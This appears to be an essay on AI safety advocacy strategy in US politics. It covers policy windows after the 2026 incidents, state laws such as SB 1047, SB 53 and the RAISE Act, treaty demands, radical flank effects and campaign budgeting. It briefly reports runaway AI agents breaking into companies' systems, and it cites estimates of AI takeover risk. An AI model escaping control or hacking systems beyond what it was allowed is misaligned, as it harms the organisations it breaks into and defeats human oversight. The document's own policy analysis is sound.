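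No binding federal safety rule for AI developers appears to have followed by early December. Bills and drafts were circulating, some with bipartisan support, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Democrats had promised to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, but the hearings that dominated the first week of December were about Nvidia, after a national-security scandal involving its chief executive.

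Officials acted faster around the time of that scandal than they had after the runaway agents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later it put seven Asian companies on its trade blacklist. The department did not need a new law because it could already change its export rules. A group that wants quick results after an incident should therefore find out beforehand which agencies could act under existing powers.

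### What advocates caused

Much of the response was under way before the agents escaped. Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft on 4 June, and Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* notes that it already required safety testing and independent audits. The FRONTIER Act came out of that draft. By 1 July, following an executive order in June, the White House was reportedly in advanced talks with AI companies about voluntary safety standards. Some voluntary agreement was probably coming anyway, although the promise to prevent unintended hacking looks like a response to the incidents.

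Advocates more plausibly influenced the Kill Switch Act. ControlAI, the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI all backed it. A bill with revenue thresholds, a procedure for issuing orders and a scale of daily fines is hard to write in two days, so somebody had probably started drafting it earlier. But an endorsement does not show that a group wrote the bill or persuaded anyone to sponsor it. Lieu and Moran cited the OpenAI incident themselves and might well have acted without outside help.

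The September publicity came largely from people inside the industry. Advocacy groups may have influenced some of them over the years, but that would be very hard to trace. The events probably drew most of the attention, while advocates and other specialists contributed some of the bills' content, such as outside audits and incident reports. A group that wants credit should be able to produce dated drafts and show which of its clauses appeared in later bills. No law has resulted, so even a large contribution to these bills has not yet reduced the risk through legislation.

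### Waiting for a window or building demand

Kingdon compared advocates to surfers waiting for a big wave. There is a case for waiting, since no advocacy budget could have bought the attention that AI received in the summer of 2026. Money spent in quiet years mostly goes to persuading officials who have no reason to act. A group that waits can also adapt its request to the kind of incident that occurs, and if nothing happens it still has the money.

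*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes the opposite case. Its author objects to treating political will as fixed. He runs a think tank that does this work and asks readers to discount his view accordingly. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. By his count, 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities, but only about three push for safety even when it does them some political harm. If an incident happens before officials have considered the larger danger, they may fix only the visible problem. He thought Fable 5, an Anthropic model released earlier in 2026, had opened a brief window in which policymakers still worried about the wrong risks.

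His own evidence also shows that persuasion is slow. He cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations with voters moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. Someone could equally conclude that building demand takes more resources than a small group has. Public concern also influences Congress unevenly. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff in which public attention on social media to the economics of AI influenced what Congress discussed, but attention to its ethics did not.

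Suppose a bill has a 5 percent chance of passing in ordinary conditions and a 25 percent chance if a window opens, and a window has a 30 percent chance of opening. A group with $1 million could save all of it for the window and raise the bill's chance then to 31 percent, which adds 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 percentage points to the bill's overall chance of passing. If the group instead spent half now on building demand and saved the rest, it would raise the bill's chance in a window only to 29 percent. That adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points, plus 0.24 points for each percentage point by which the early spending makes a window more likely. Building demand is better if the $500,000 spent early raises the chance of a window by more than 2.5 percentage points.

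Few groups could say whether it would. The answer also depends on how soon the danger comes, since a group that expects the critical decisions about AI within a few years may not get a second window.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone proposes dividing the work. Some organisations would argue that AI safety matters, some would look for measures that also serve governments' existing goals, and some would prepare rules for the period after an incident. She admits that any one organisation would be unlikely to manage all three. A group of five should probably prepare its text first, because that takes few resources and both strategies need it.

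The events of 2026 give some support to the case for building demand, since there were plenty of proposals and attention and still no law. But there were obstacles besides ignorance. The president opposed strong regulation, the House went home, and lawmakers disagreed about whether a federal law should override state ones. More conversations about extinction might not have solved any of these problems. A new group, Irreplaceable, is now trying to build demand on a larger scale. In early December it launched a campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign and costing at least $1 million, to halt all development of the most advanced AI.

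### Three ways to waste a window

The easiest mistake to avoid is reaching a legislative opening without a bill text. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a ban on superintelligence on 3 September, and two other House members announced a bill on AI agents on 9 September. Neither had been formally introduced by the middle of the month, when the House was about to leave. But having a text is not enough. The FRONTIER Act had existed in draft since June, and Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its sponsor was still hoping for a hearing in November.

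Advocates can also accept a weak measure that lets everyone drop the issue. DeLeo and colleagues warn that passing a law after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone has learned from the disaster, since many such laws just send more money to existing programmes. The White House accord could have ended the debate in this way, because it let the president and the companies say they had acted. So far it doesn't seem to have done so. Warner and two other Democratic senators introduced another AI risk bill in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, and more drafts followed the elections.

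The accord may even help advocates. Its text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A group can now ask Congress to require audits that six companies have already promised. Before welcoming a weak measure, advocates should check whether it contains a deadline, a public report or some other reason for officials to return to the subject.

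An issue can get wide publicity when there is little chance of changing policy. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and several of the industry's leaders agreed. Yet Trump was against strong regulation, and Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues found in their study of lobbying that advocates of a change seldom win when the administration opposes them. House members were also about to go home to campaign, so it was a poor month for a group to spend its reserves on lobbying them.

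### Signs that a window is open or closing

The best signs that a policy window is open come from people with power over the decision. It is probably open if party leaders support a measure, a suitable bill is scheduled, and lawmakers are arguing about wording instead of whether to act. Two AI issues looked quite different by these signs at the start of December 2026.

| Sign | Safety rules for AI developers | Limits on chip exports |
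|---|---|---|
| Support from House leaders | No agreed measure to support | Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both in favour |
| A bill with a date | None fixed | The year-end defence bill |
| Agreement on the text | Several competing bills | Lawmakers revising language from four related bills |
| The administration | Trump preferred "self-policing" | Had approved some sales to China, but was tightening one rule |

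A decision on chip exports already appeared possible, while safety rules were only on the agenda. A group that had drafted a clause on exports had reason to act at once if it believed the clause would reduce the risk. A group working on safety rules had more reason to help lawmakers agree on a text before the new Congress met in January.

A window may be closing when the legislature nears a break, another story takes over the hearings, or officials begin to describe the problem as solved. Attention also tends to fade once people see what a solution would cost. A split between a bill's sponsors is another bad sign. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and considering whether to go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican partner. That could produce a stronger bill, but the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

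Congress will be better prepared for the next AI incident. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. Caucus members will probably need proposals within days of an incident, so advocates have good reason to meet with them beforehand.

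## Deciding how much to ask for

An advocate meeting with a legislator has to ask for something specific, and groups that agree about the danger often disagree about how much to ask for. Some ask for rules that a legislature might pass this year. Others look for measures that officials already want for other reasons. A few demand an international halt to the most advanced AI because they think nothing less would be enough.

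### Three approaches

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) defends starting with modest measures. Winter and Bullock dispute the common assumption that making AI safer has to slow it down. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building up their capacity to act later. Their first steps include rules that make developers report on their work and publish some of what they know. They favor this approach even though they see a distinct possibility that AI will change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and they conclude that almost anything a government can do to improve the odds slightly is worth doing.

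Modest bills can still fail. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (June 2026), Hashim expected a federal compromise bill to fail regardless of what safety advocates thought of it, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested in November 2025 that some advocates should take officials' priorities as given and look for policies that serve those priorities and also reduce risk. A government that wants economic growth might pay for AI that speeds up vaccine development, which would also help against engineered pathogens. One that worries about national security might hire experts to test AI models. Almost any government has reason to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on its power grid or hospitals.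 Whittlestone insists that the benefit to officials' priorities must be genuine, and she warns against misrepresenting safety policies to get them adopted.

The economist Robin Hanson gives a more general argument for avoiding the main political battles in *Policy Tug-O-War*. Policies can vary in thousands of ways, but most political argument concerns a few questions, such as whether taxes should be higher or lower. Hanson cites Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal's finding that a single dimension accounts for 85 percent of the variation in congressional votes. He compares these disputes to a tug-of-war, in which someone who joins either team will barely move the rope and has little reason to think she knows better than everyone else which way it should go. He advises her to pull the rope sideways, because few people will resist and few have looked for improvements in that direction. On taxes,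 for example, she could leave the overall rate alone and propose changing what the government taxes.

Hanson admits that such proposals struggle to attract support or attention, because people cannot tell whose side the proposer is on. Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA has had this trouble. Officials in both parties favour it, but nobody treats it as urgent. His advice may also be harder to follow on AI than it was a few years ago, because people now take sides on whether there should be more or less regulation.

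The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, asks for much more. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes its work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the risks of advanced AI and the need for a global halt. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argued that "nothing but the full unvarnished message will motivate the action that is required". It expected some officials to dismiss it or stop inviting it, and accepted this in exchange for a reputation for speaking plainly.

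MIRI's researchers have drafted the treaty they want. It would limit the scale of AI training, ban research that leads toward superintelligence, and let countries check one another's compliance. The November 2025 version would have prohibited training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, far fewer than companies were already using for their best models. MIRI's *Summary* explains that countries could impose sanctions on a state that tried to build superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, attack the facilities involved. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will to do so does not exist.

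ControlAI wants a treaty as well. Its founder argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. PauseAI, an international protest group, wants governments to agree to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe.

The bill in Congress closest to these demands is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that courts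 could dissolve a company that broke the law. The bill's summary defines a system as superintelligent if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some models already on sale meet that definition, so the drafters may need to narrow it.

According to the September 2026 commentary *AI 185 preference cascade*, it was suddenly "not so crazy" to imagine a ban on AI superintelligence passing. That seems optimistic, because Republicans controlled Congress and President Trump opposed the idea. The day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill, he told the United Nations that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

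The three approaches overlap in practice. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal evaluations of advanced AI, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team called it an "exciting step". ControlAI backed the AI Kill Switch Act, which stops well short of a ban. The groups that want a halt will evidently accept smaller measures along the way. They differ from Winter and Bullock in the final goal they tell officials about.

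### From SB 1047 to the Illinois audit law

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis written for a hearing that April, describes a bill that covered AI developers and the companies that rent them computing power, and that created a state body to oversee the development of powerful models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* required developers, before training such a model, to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the main thresholds as a cost of $100 million and 10²⁶ calculations in training.

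The bill would have imposed a form of liability on developers (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Critics said it would punish developers for what other people did with their models and discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to use and modify.

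Wiener made large concessions in August. He dropped the new regulatory agency, leaving a smaller board, and removed the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements. He also limited the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The other large opponents still opposed the bill. An advocate in a similar position should try to find out beforehand which opponent each concession will win over, because a concession not aimed at a particular opponent may not win any support.

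The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi, a supporter of the bill, replied that it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

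Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their final report in June 2025 recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to fit the report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same size measure as SB 1047, so Newsom's complaint about targeting large models cannot have been his only reason for the veto. SB 53's weaker duties and the milder opposition to it probably mattered more. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking him to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead of separate Californian rules.

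New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished with SB 53. The bill, written by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, was stronger than SB 53. It banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it. She signed it in December after the sponsors agreed to amendments that dropped the ban on risky releases, cut the fines by 90% and brought much of the text into line with California's. In return, New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and gained an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

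| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
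| Ban on releases with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

If thezvi is right about what SB 1047 mostly required, the bill's supporters recovered much of it in SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. They lost nearly all the provisions that would apply when a company's plan was bad, so a company that publishes an inadequate plan and follows it breaks few of SB 53's rules.

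Illinois restored one of the missing parts in 2026 with SB 315, which requires independent audits. State Representative Daniel Didech and State Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored the law, and OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, backed it. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the measures the company has supported. Chris Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, so the list is also public relations, and the company's letter to Newsom suggests that its support for SB 53 was lukewarm at the time.

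### Whether small laws lead to larger ones

People who favour modest measures often expect them to make stronger ones easier. Officials gain staff and experience, companies get used to complying, and legislators learn that the industry survives. People who want a halt worry that a weak law will let everyone feel that they have dealt with the problem. The disagreement matters a great deal when a group estimates a law's value:

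Value of a small law = risk it removes directly + change in the chance of a larger law × risk the larger law would remove

Suppose a transparency law removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, and a treaty would remove 3 points. If the law makes the treaty 2 percentage points more likely, its indirect benefit is 0.06 points, more than its direct benefit. If it makes the treaty 2 points less likely, it does more harm than good. The law breaks even if it lowers the treaty's chances by about 1.7 percentage points, a change no advocate could detect.

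The state laws give the optimists some encouragement. New York's law borrowed from California's, and Illinois then added audits. In September 2026 the sponsors of all three laws went further, calling on AI companies to negotiate a joint limit on the pace of development, with outside verification (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). That week, on 9 September, OpenAI's Lehane also went further, asking for mandatory national safety rules and endorsing four more California bills, including one on auditors and one that would make DNA suppliers follow federal screening standards. He hopes that states will converge on common rules that Congress can later adopt, although a federal law could also override the state laws.

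But the earlier laws may have had little to do with the new demands. Gounardes and colleagues cited that summer's reports of AI agents breaking into companies' systems. Lehane said OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills because of a recent jump in its models' capabilities. He also wanted a duty to notify any organisation whose systems a model had broken into, which suggests the existing laws did not clearly require this. The lawmakers asked the companies to slow development because they expected government to act too slowly.

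SB 1047 may show that a large demand can help even when it fails. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. Three of its sponsoring organisations, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, made a similar claim in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The organisations had an interest in saying so, and a governor rejecting a popular bill has reason to be gracious, but the veto led directly to the expert report on which SB 53 was based. Wiener might have obtained something like SB 53 by asking for it in 2024, so it is impossible to tell whether asking for more helped.

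Experiments give the pessimists some support. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein told some participants about a cheap alternative to the tax, enrolling households in renewable energy by default. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, learning of this alternative reduced support for the tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the alternative would achieve. To avoid this effect, a group campaigning for a transparency law can say publicly that the law will not prevent a catastrophe, even if its allies would prefer a more optimistic message.

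A modest agreement can stall further progress or lead to it. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere removed the fallout that had alarmed the public, and protest faded. The superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not come into force. By contrast, the 1985 convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in any chemical, but two years later governments agreed to halve their use of the main ones, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. Unlike the test ban, the ozone agreements provided for regular reviews of the science, and manufacturers were also developing substitutes. A group that settles for a small law should therefore fight for a review date or a reporting duty that will bring the subject back.

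### How much time is left

SB 53 took effect nearly two years after Wiener introduced SB 1047, and it was weaker than that first bill. That pace may be good enough if the critical decisions about AI are twenty years away, but if AI transforms society within five years, as Dickens thought quite possible, advocates might get through only two or three more rounds of legislation.

Short timelines do not clearly favour the largest demands. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons needed about ten years to get a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power joined it. An AI treaty would need the countries that lead in AI to join. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, one of the more detailed optimistic scenarios, *AI 2040: Plan A*, depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2028 could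 reasonably conclude that neither a treaty nor a series of small laws will come in time, and campaign instead for emergency powers that an existing agency could use.

How much to ask for also depends on how large one thinks the risk is. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks early regulation is likely to lock in bad rules. The head of CeSIA replies that the disagreement stems mainly from Ball's lower estimate of the risk. If the chance of an AI takeover is close to one in two, a clumsy law is a minor worry. The reply cites Greenblatt's latest estimates of that chance, about 45 percent on the current path and 19 percent with a strong international agreement. A reader who accepts those estimates will have little enthusiasm for a reporting deadline, while one who puts the risk at 1 percent may think a halt would do far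 more harm than good.

### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

A group that demands a halt might make smaller demands look reasonable, even if it has no chance of winning one. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. Herbert Haines introduced the term in the 1980s, after finding that moderate civil rights organisations received more money from outside donors as Black activism became more militant. The effect can also be negative if the public blames the whole movement for what its most extreme members do.

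*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about a moderate animal-rights or climate group, whose description stayed the same, and a second group in the same movement, whose description varied. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and supported it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics had no such effect.

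That result weakens the usual argument about AI. MIRI has a radical agenda but pursues it by publishing books, drafting treaties and talking to officials, so the experiments give little reason to expect its demand for a halt to make an audit law more popular. Groups whose members block the doors of AI companies are closer to what the researchers tested.

A study of real protests found a smaller effect in the same direction. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same sample of about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental charity, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop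 Oil. The study had no control group, so other events that month could have contributed to the rise. Supporting a charity is also quite different from supporting a law.

However, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found across six experiments in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that radical actions such as blocking roads and damaging property reduced support for the movements that used them. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a protest can make its organisers unpopular while making a neighbouring group look sensible. But they give little reason to hope that another group's blockade will help pass a bill, because all of this research concerns the public. A legislator who has just had protesters removed from her office may not distinguish as carefully between AI safety groups.

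### The campaign for a nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze is probably the best historical test of a large and simple demand. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify the other's compliance. She chose a halt partly because ordinary people could understand it without knowing the details of missile negotiations. The proposal went much further than the arms-control treaties of the time, but not as far as the disarmament that many peace groups wanted, and neither country would have to act alone.

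The idea of a nuclear freeze spread quickly. Most of the Vermont towns that considered it at their meetings in March 1982 endorsed it. In June, about a million people attended a rally for disarmament in New York. That autumn, nine of the ten states that voted on a freeze approved it. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983.

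By then members had attached so many qualifications to the freeze resolution that people who disagreed about nuclear weapons could all vote for it. One amendment would have cancelled the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set period. Later that month the House also voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate set the resolution aside in the autumn. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

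So the campaign didn't get the freeze it asked for, but its influence on later policy is harder to judge. In 1983 several senators proposed a compromise called the build-down, which required each country to retire more than one old warhead for every new one it deployed in certain categories. Reagan added a version of it to his negotiating position that October. The following January he gave a much more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate an entire class of missiles, which went further than a freeze. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that public pressure helped push Reagan toward arms control. Gorbachev's arrival and Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons were surely important too, and the campaign was already in decline by the time of the treaty.

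The build-down fits both sides' theories. A large demand seems to have created room for a smaller one, as the radical flank argument predicts. The smaller one also gave politicians something to support instead of the freeze. David Meyer, in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), describes how mainstream politicians took up weaker forms of the movement's cause as the movement lost influence. Irreplaceable's new campaign, which is modeled on the freeze, should expect Congress to offer it a resolution with similar qualifications, and would be wise to decide in advance which ones it could accept.

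### Whether to mention extinction

A group can ask for a small law and explain that it fears human extinction, or ask for a large one and talk only about jobs and hacking. But groups with modest demands tend not to mention extinction. They worry that officials will think they are cranks, stop listening before the practical part of the meeting, or not invite them back.

The head of CeSIA objected to this habit in his July 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He writes that staff at some think tanks discuss extinction freely with him, but nearly all of those think tanks obscure the subject in public. CeSIA itself removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake. About ten civil-society groups also drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for limits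 on dangerous AI, but the final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because its drafters feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, then sent its own submission instead.

He argues that officials will never hear about the danger if the people who know most about it keep quiet. He also thinks that a recommendation is easy to weaken when advocates leave out their real reason for it. Suppose an advocate persuades an official to support AI audits by talking about consumer fraud. If a company then proposes limiting the audits to fraud, the official will see no reason to refuse.

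He accepts that outspoken groups can lose access to technical and diplomatic meetings. He responds that different organisations should play different roles, and that a cautious group can invite researchers who will speak more plainly. He also allows that a first meeting may not be the place for the bluntest version, particularly if the recommendation makes sense without it. After a summit in Delhi, Ball reported that many people in global policy circles consider talk of human-level AI impolite and regard it as an American imperialist idea. If officials distrust American companies, the same warning may work better from an advocate with no connection to those companies.

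The best experimental evidence about the public concerns a different objection, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about them but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more. So naming extinction probably won't alienate people who care about other problems, but extinction may not become their main concern.

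The CeSIA essay mentions research by the organisation Seismic suggesting that people come to worry about AI through things they already care about, such as their jobs or their children's mental health. An advocate could start with one of these concerns and then explain the larger danger. This would be more honest than leaving the danger out, and perhaps more persuasive than opening with it.

Evidence about officials is much weaker, because nobody seems to have randomly assigned legislators to hear about extinction or not. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* reports that Canadian legislators signed a ControlAI statement that compares the extinction risk from superintelligence to nuclear war and calls for an international ban. The signatures show that some legislators will accept plain language about extinction, but not how many were put off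 by it. A count of refusals would be more useful to other groups than another list of signatures.

Speaking plainly about existential risk also seems to have become less socially risky in 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, endorsed the Sanders bill and said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The sponsors of the three state laws were more careful that month, warning of models "going rogue" and of a catastrophe but not mentioning extinction.

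The text of a law doesn't have to address whether extinction is a realistic risk, even if its advocates do. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Legislators can vote for that definition whether they fear extinction or consider it science fiction.

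## Pursuing one fight or several

Most groups can think of several demands worth winning, but each one takes a lot of work before it has any chance of success. The Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that Jason Green-Lowe ran, drafted a model bill that would have created a federal office for AI safety. People kept asking which department should run it, so the staff had to study how three departments were organised and talk to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate and did not want to enforce safety rules. They settled on a new office in the Commerce Department. Little of this work would have helped with a bill on laboratory safety.

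A group that takes on four unrelated bills needs resources like these for each one and has to divide its time with officials among them. Green-Lowe warned that politicians are too busy to sort through alternatives, and advised advocates to bring one policy and ask the office to champion it. Nobody seems to have measured how many requests an official remembers, but an adviser who hears four from the same group can grant the easiest and feel that she has helped.

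### Budgets and thresholds

A campaign below a certain size may achieve very little. As an invented example, suppose that a campaign's chance of winning is p = x²/(1 + x²), where x is its spending in millions of dollars. The first $500,000 gives it a 20 percent chance, and the next $500,000 adds 30 points, because by then the group has a text, a sponsor and some allies. Returns then diminish, and the fourth $500,000 adds only 11 points.

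The table shows how many wins a group could expect on average if it split its budget equally among fights of equal value.

| Total budget | One fight | Two fights | Three fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| $2 million | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| $3 million | 0.90 | 1.38 | 1.50 |

The group should put everything into one fight if it has $1 million and choose two if it has $2 million. The options are equally good at about $1.4 million. Concentrating on one fight is therefore better only while the budget is small relative to the threshold, the amount at which a campaign gets the most for each dollar, which is around $1 million in this formula. Focusing on one fight is good advice for a group of five people but may be bad advice for a large one.

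The best choice depends on how much other groups have already spent. If a good bill has already received $500,000, another $500,000 raises its chance of passing from 20 to 50 percent. The same money would add only 20 percentage points in a fight that nobody had started, and about 6 points if the bill had already received $2 million. A small group should therefore look for campaigns that are roughly half funded before starting its own.

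The choice also depends on how the fights are related. If two bills would create the same audits by different routes, the group needs only one of them to pass. With $2 million, it has an 80 percent chance of success if it concentrates on one bill and a 75 percent chance of at least one win if it backs both, so concentrating is slightly better in this case.

No advocate knows how large or long a campaign a real bill requires. The best guide is probably the smallest campaign that has won something similar. Former legislative staff can often say how many people it had and how long it took.

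### Reasons to take on several

In the summer of 2001, Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights, and President Bush was negotiating a guest-worker programme with Mexico. After the attacks of 11 September, national attention shifted to security and both efforts stopped. Green-Lowe uses the example to show that a sensible campaign can fail through bad luck. That risk is also a reason not to depend entirely on one bill, especially for a group whose funders might leave after a defeat.

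A group can more easily reduce the risk of choosing the wrong bill if it can delay most of its spending. Suppose a group has $1 million and one of two bills, each equally likely, will reach a vote. If it prepares for only one, it has a 50 percent chance of choosing correctly and then a 50 percent chance of winning, or 25 percent overall. If it spends $100,000 preparing for each and puts the other $800,000 into whichever reaches a vote, its chance of winning is about 45 percent. This comparison overstates the second plan's advantage, because a group cannot put off building relationships until the last month, and because a group that prepares for only one bill keeps most of its money if it guesses wrong. Even so, drafting a second bill costs little compared with running a second campaign.

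Some of the work also carries over from one fight to the next. Staff who have earned the trust of a committee's advisers can bring them another bill, and Green-Lowe argues that advocates learn politics mainly by practising it. He recommends matching requests to what legislators already care about. Senator Chuck Grassley likes to protect whistleblowers, for example, and Senator Josh Hawley distrusts large technology companies, so he might support mandatory audits. Two bills before the same committee may take little more work than one. Much less of the work carries over if the second bill is in another legislature or involves a different scientific field.

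### Dividing the work between groups

In 2025 Green-Lowe listed eleven policies that he called "orphaned" because, as far as he knew, nobody had worked them out in enough detail and taken them to the people who could adopt them. Researchers had proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise to share enormous future profits with the rest of humanity, but nobody had written the clause a company would add to its charter. Others had suggested that the government promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for agreeing on safety standards, but nobody had drafted the letter an official would sign. The list also included compulsory insurance for AI developers and a crisis hotline between governments.

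He said he knew of no AI safety issue that already had enough drafters or lobbyists. He left transparency rules off his list of orphaned policies because Congress already had several bills on them. The list was his own impression, and he invited corrections. Some of the policies may lack promoters because they are hard to make work. His own group, for example, supported compulsory insurance but never satisfactorily settled how much cover to require. The list has also become dated, because in September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents.

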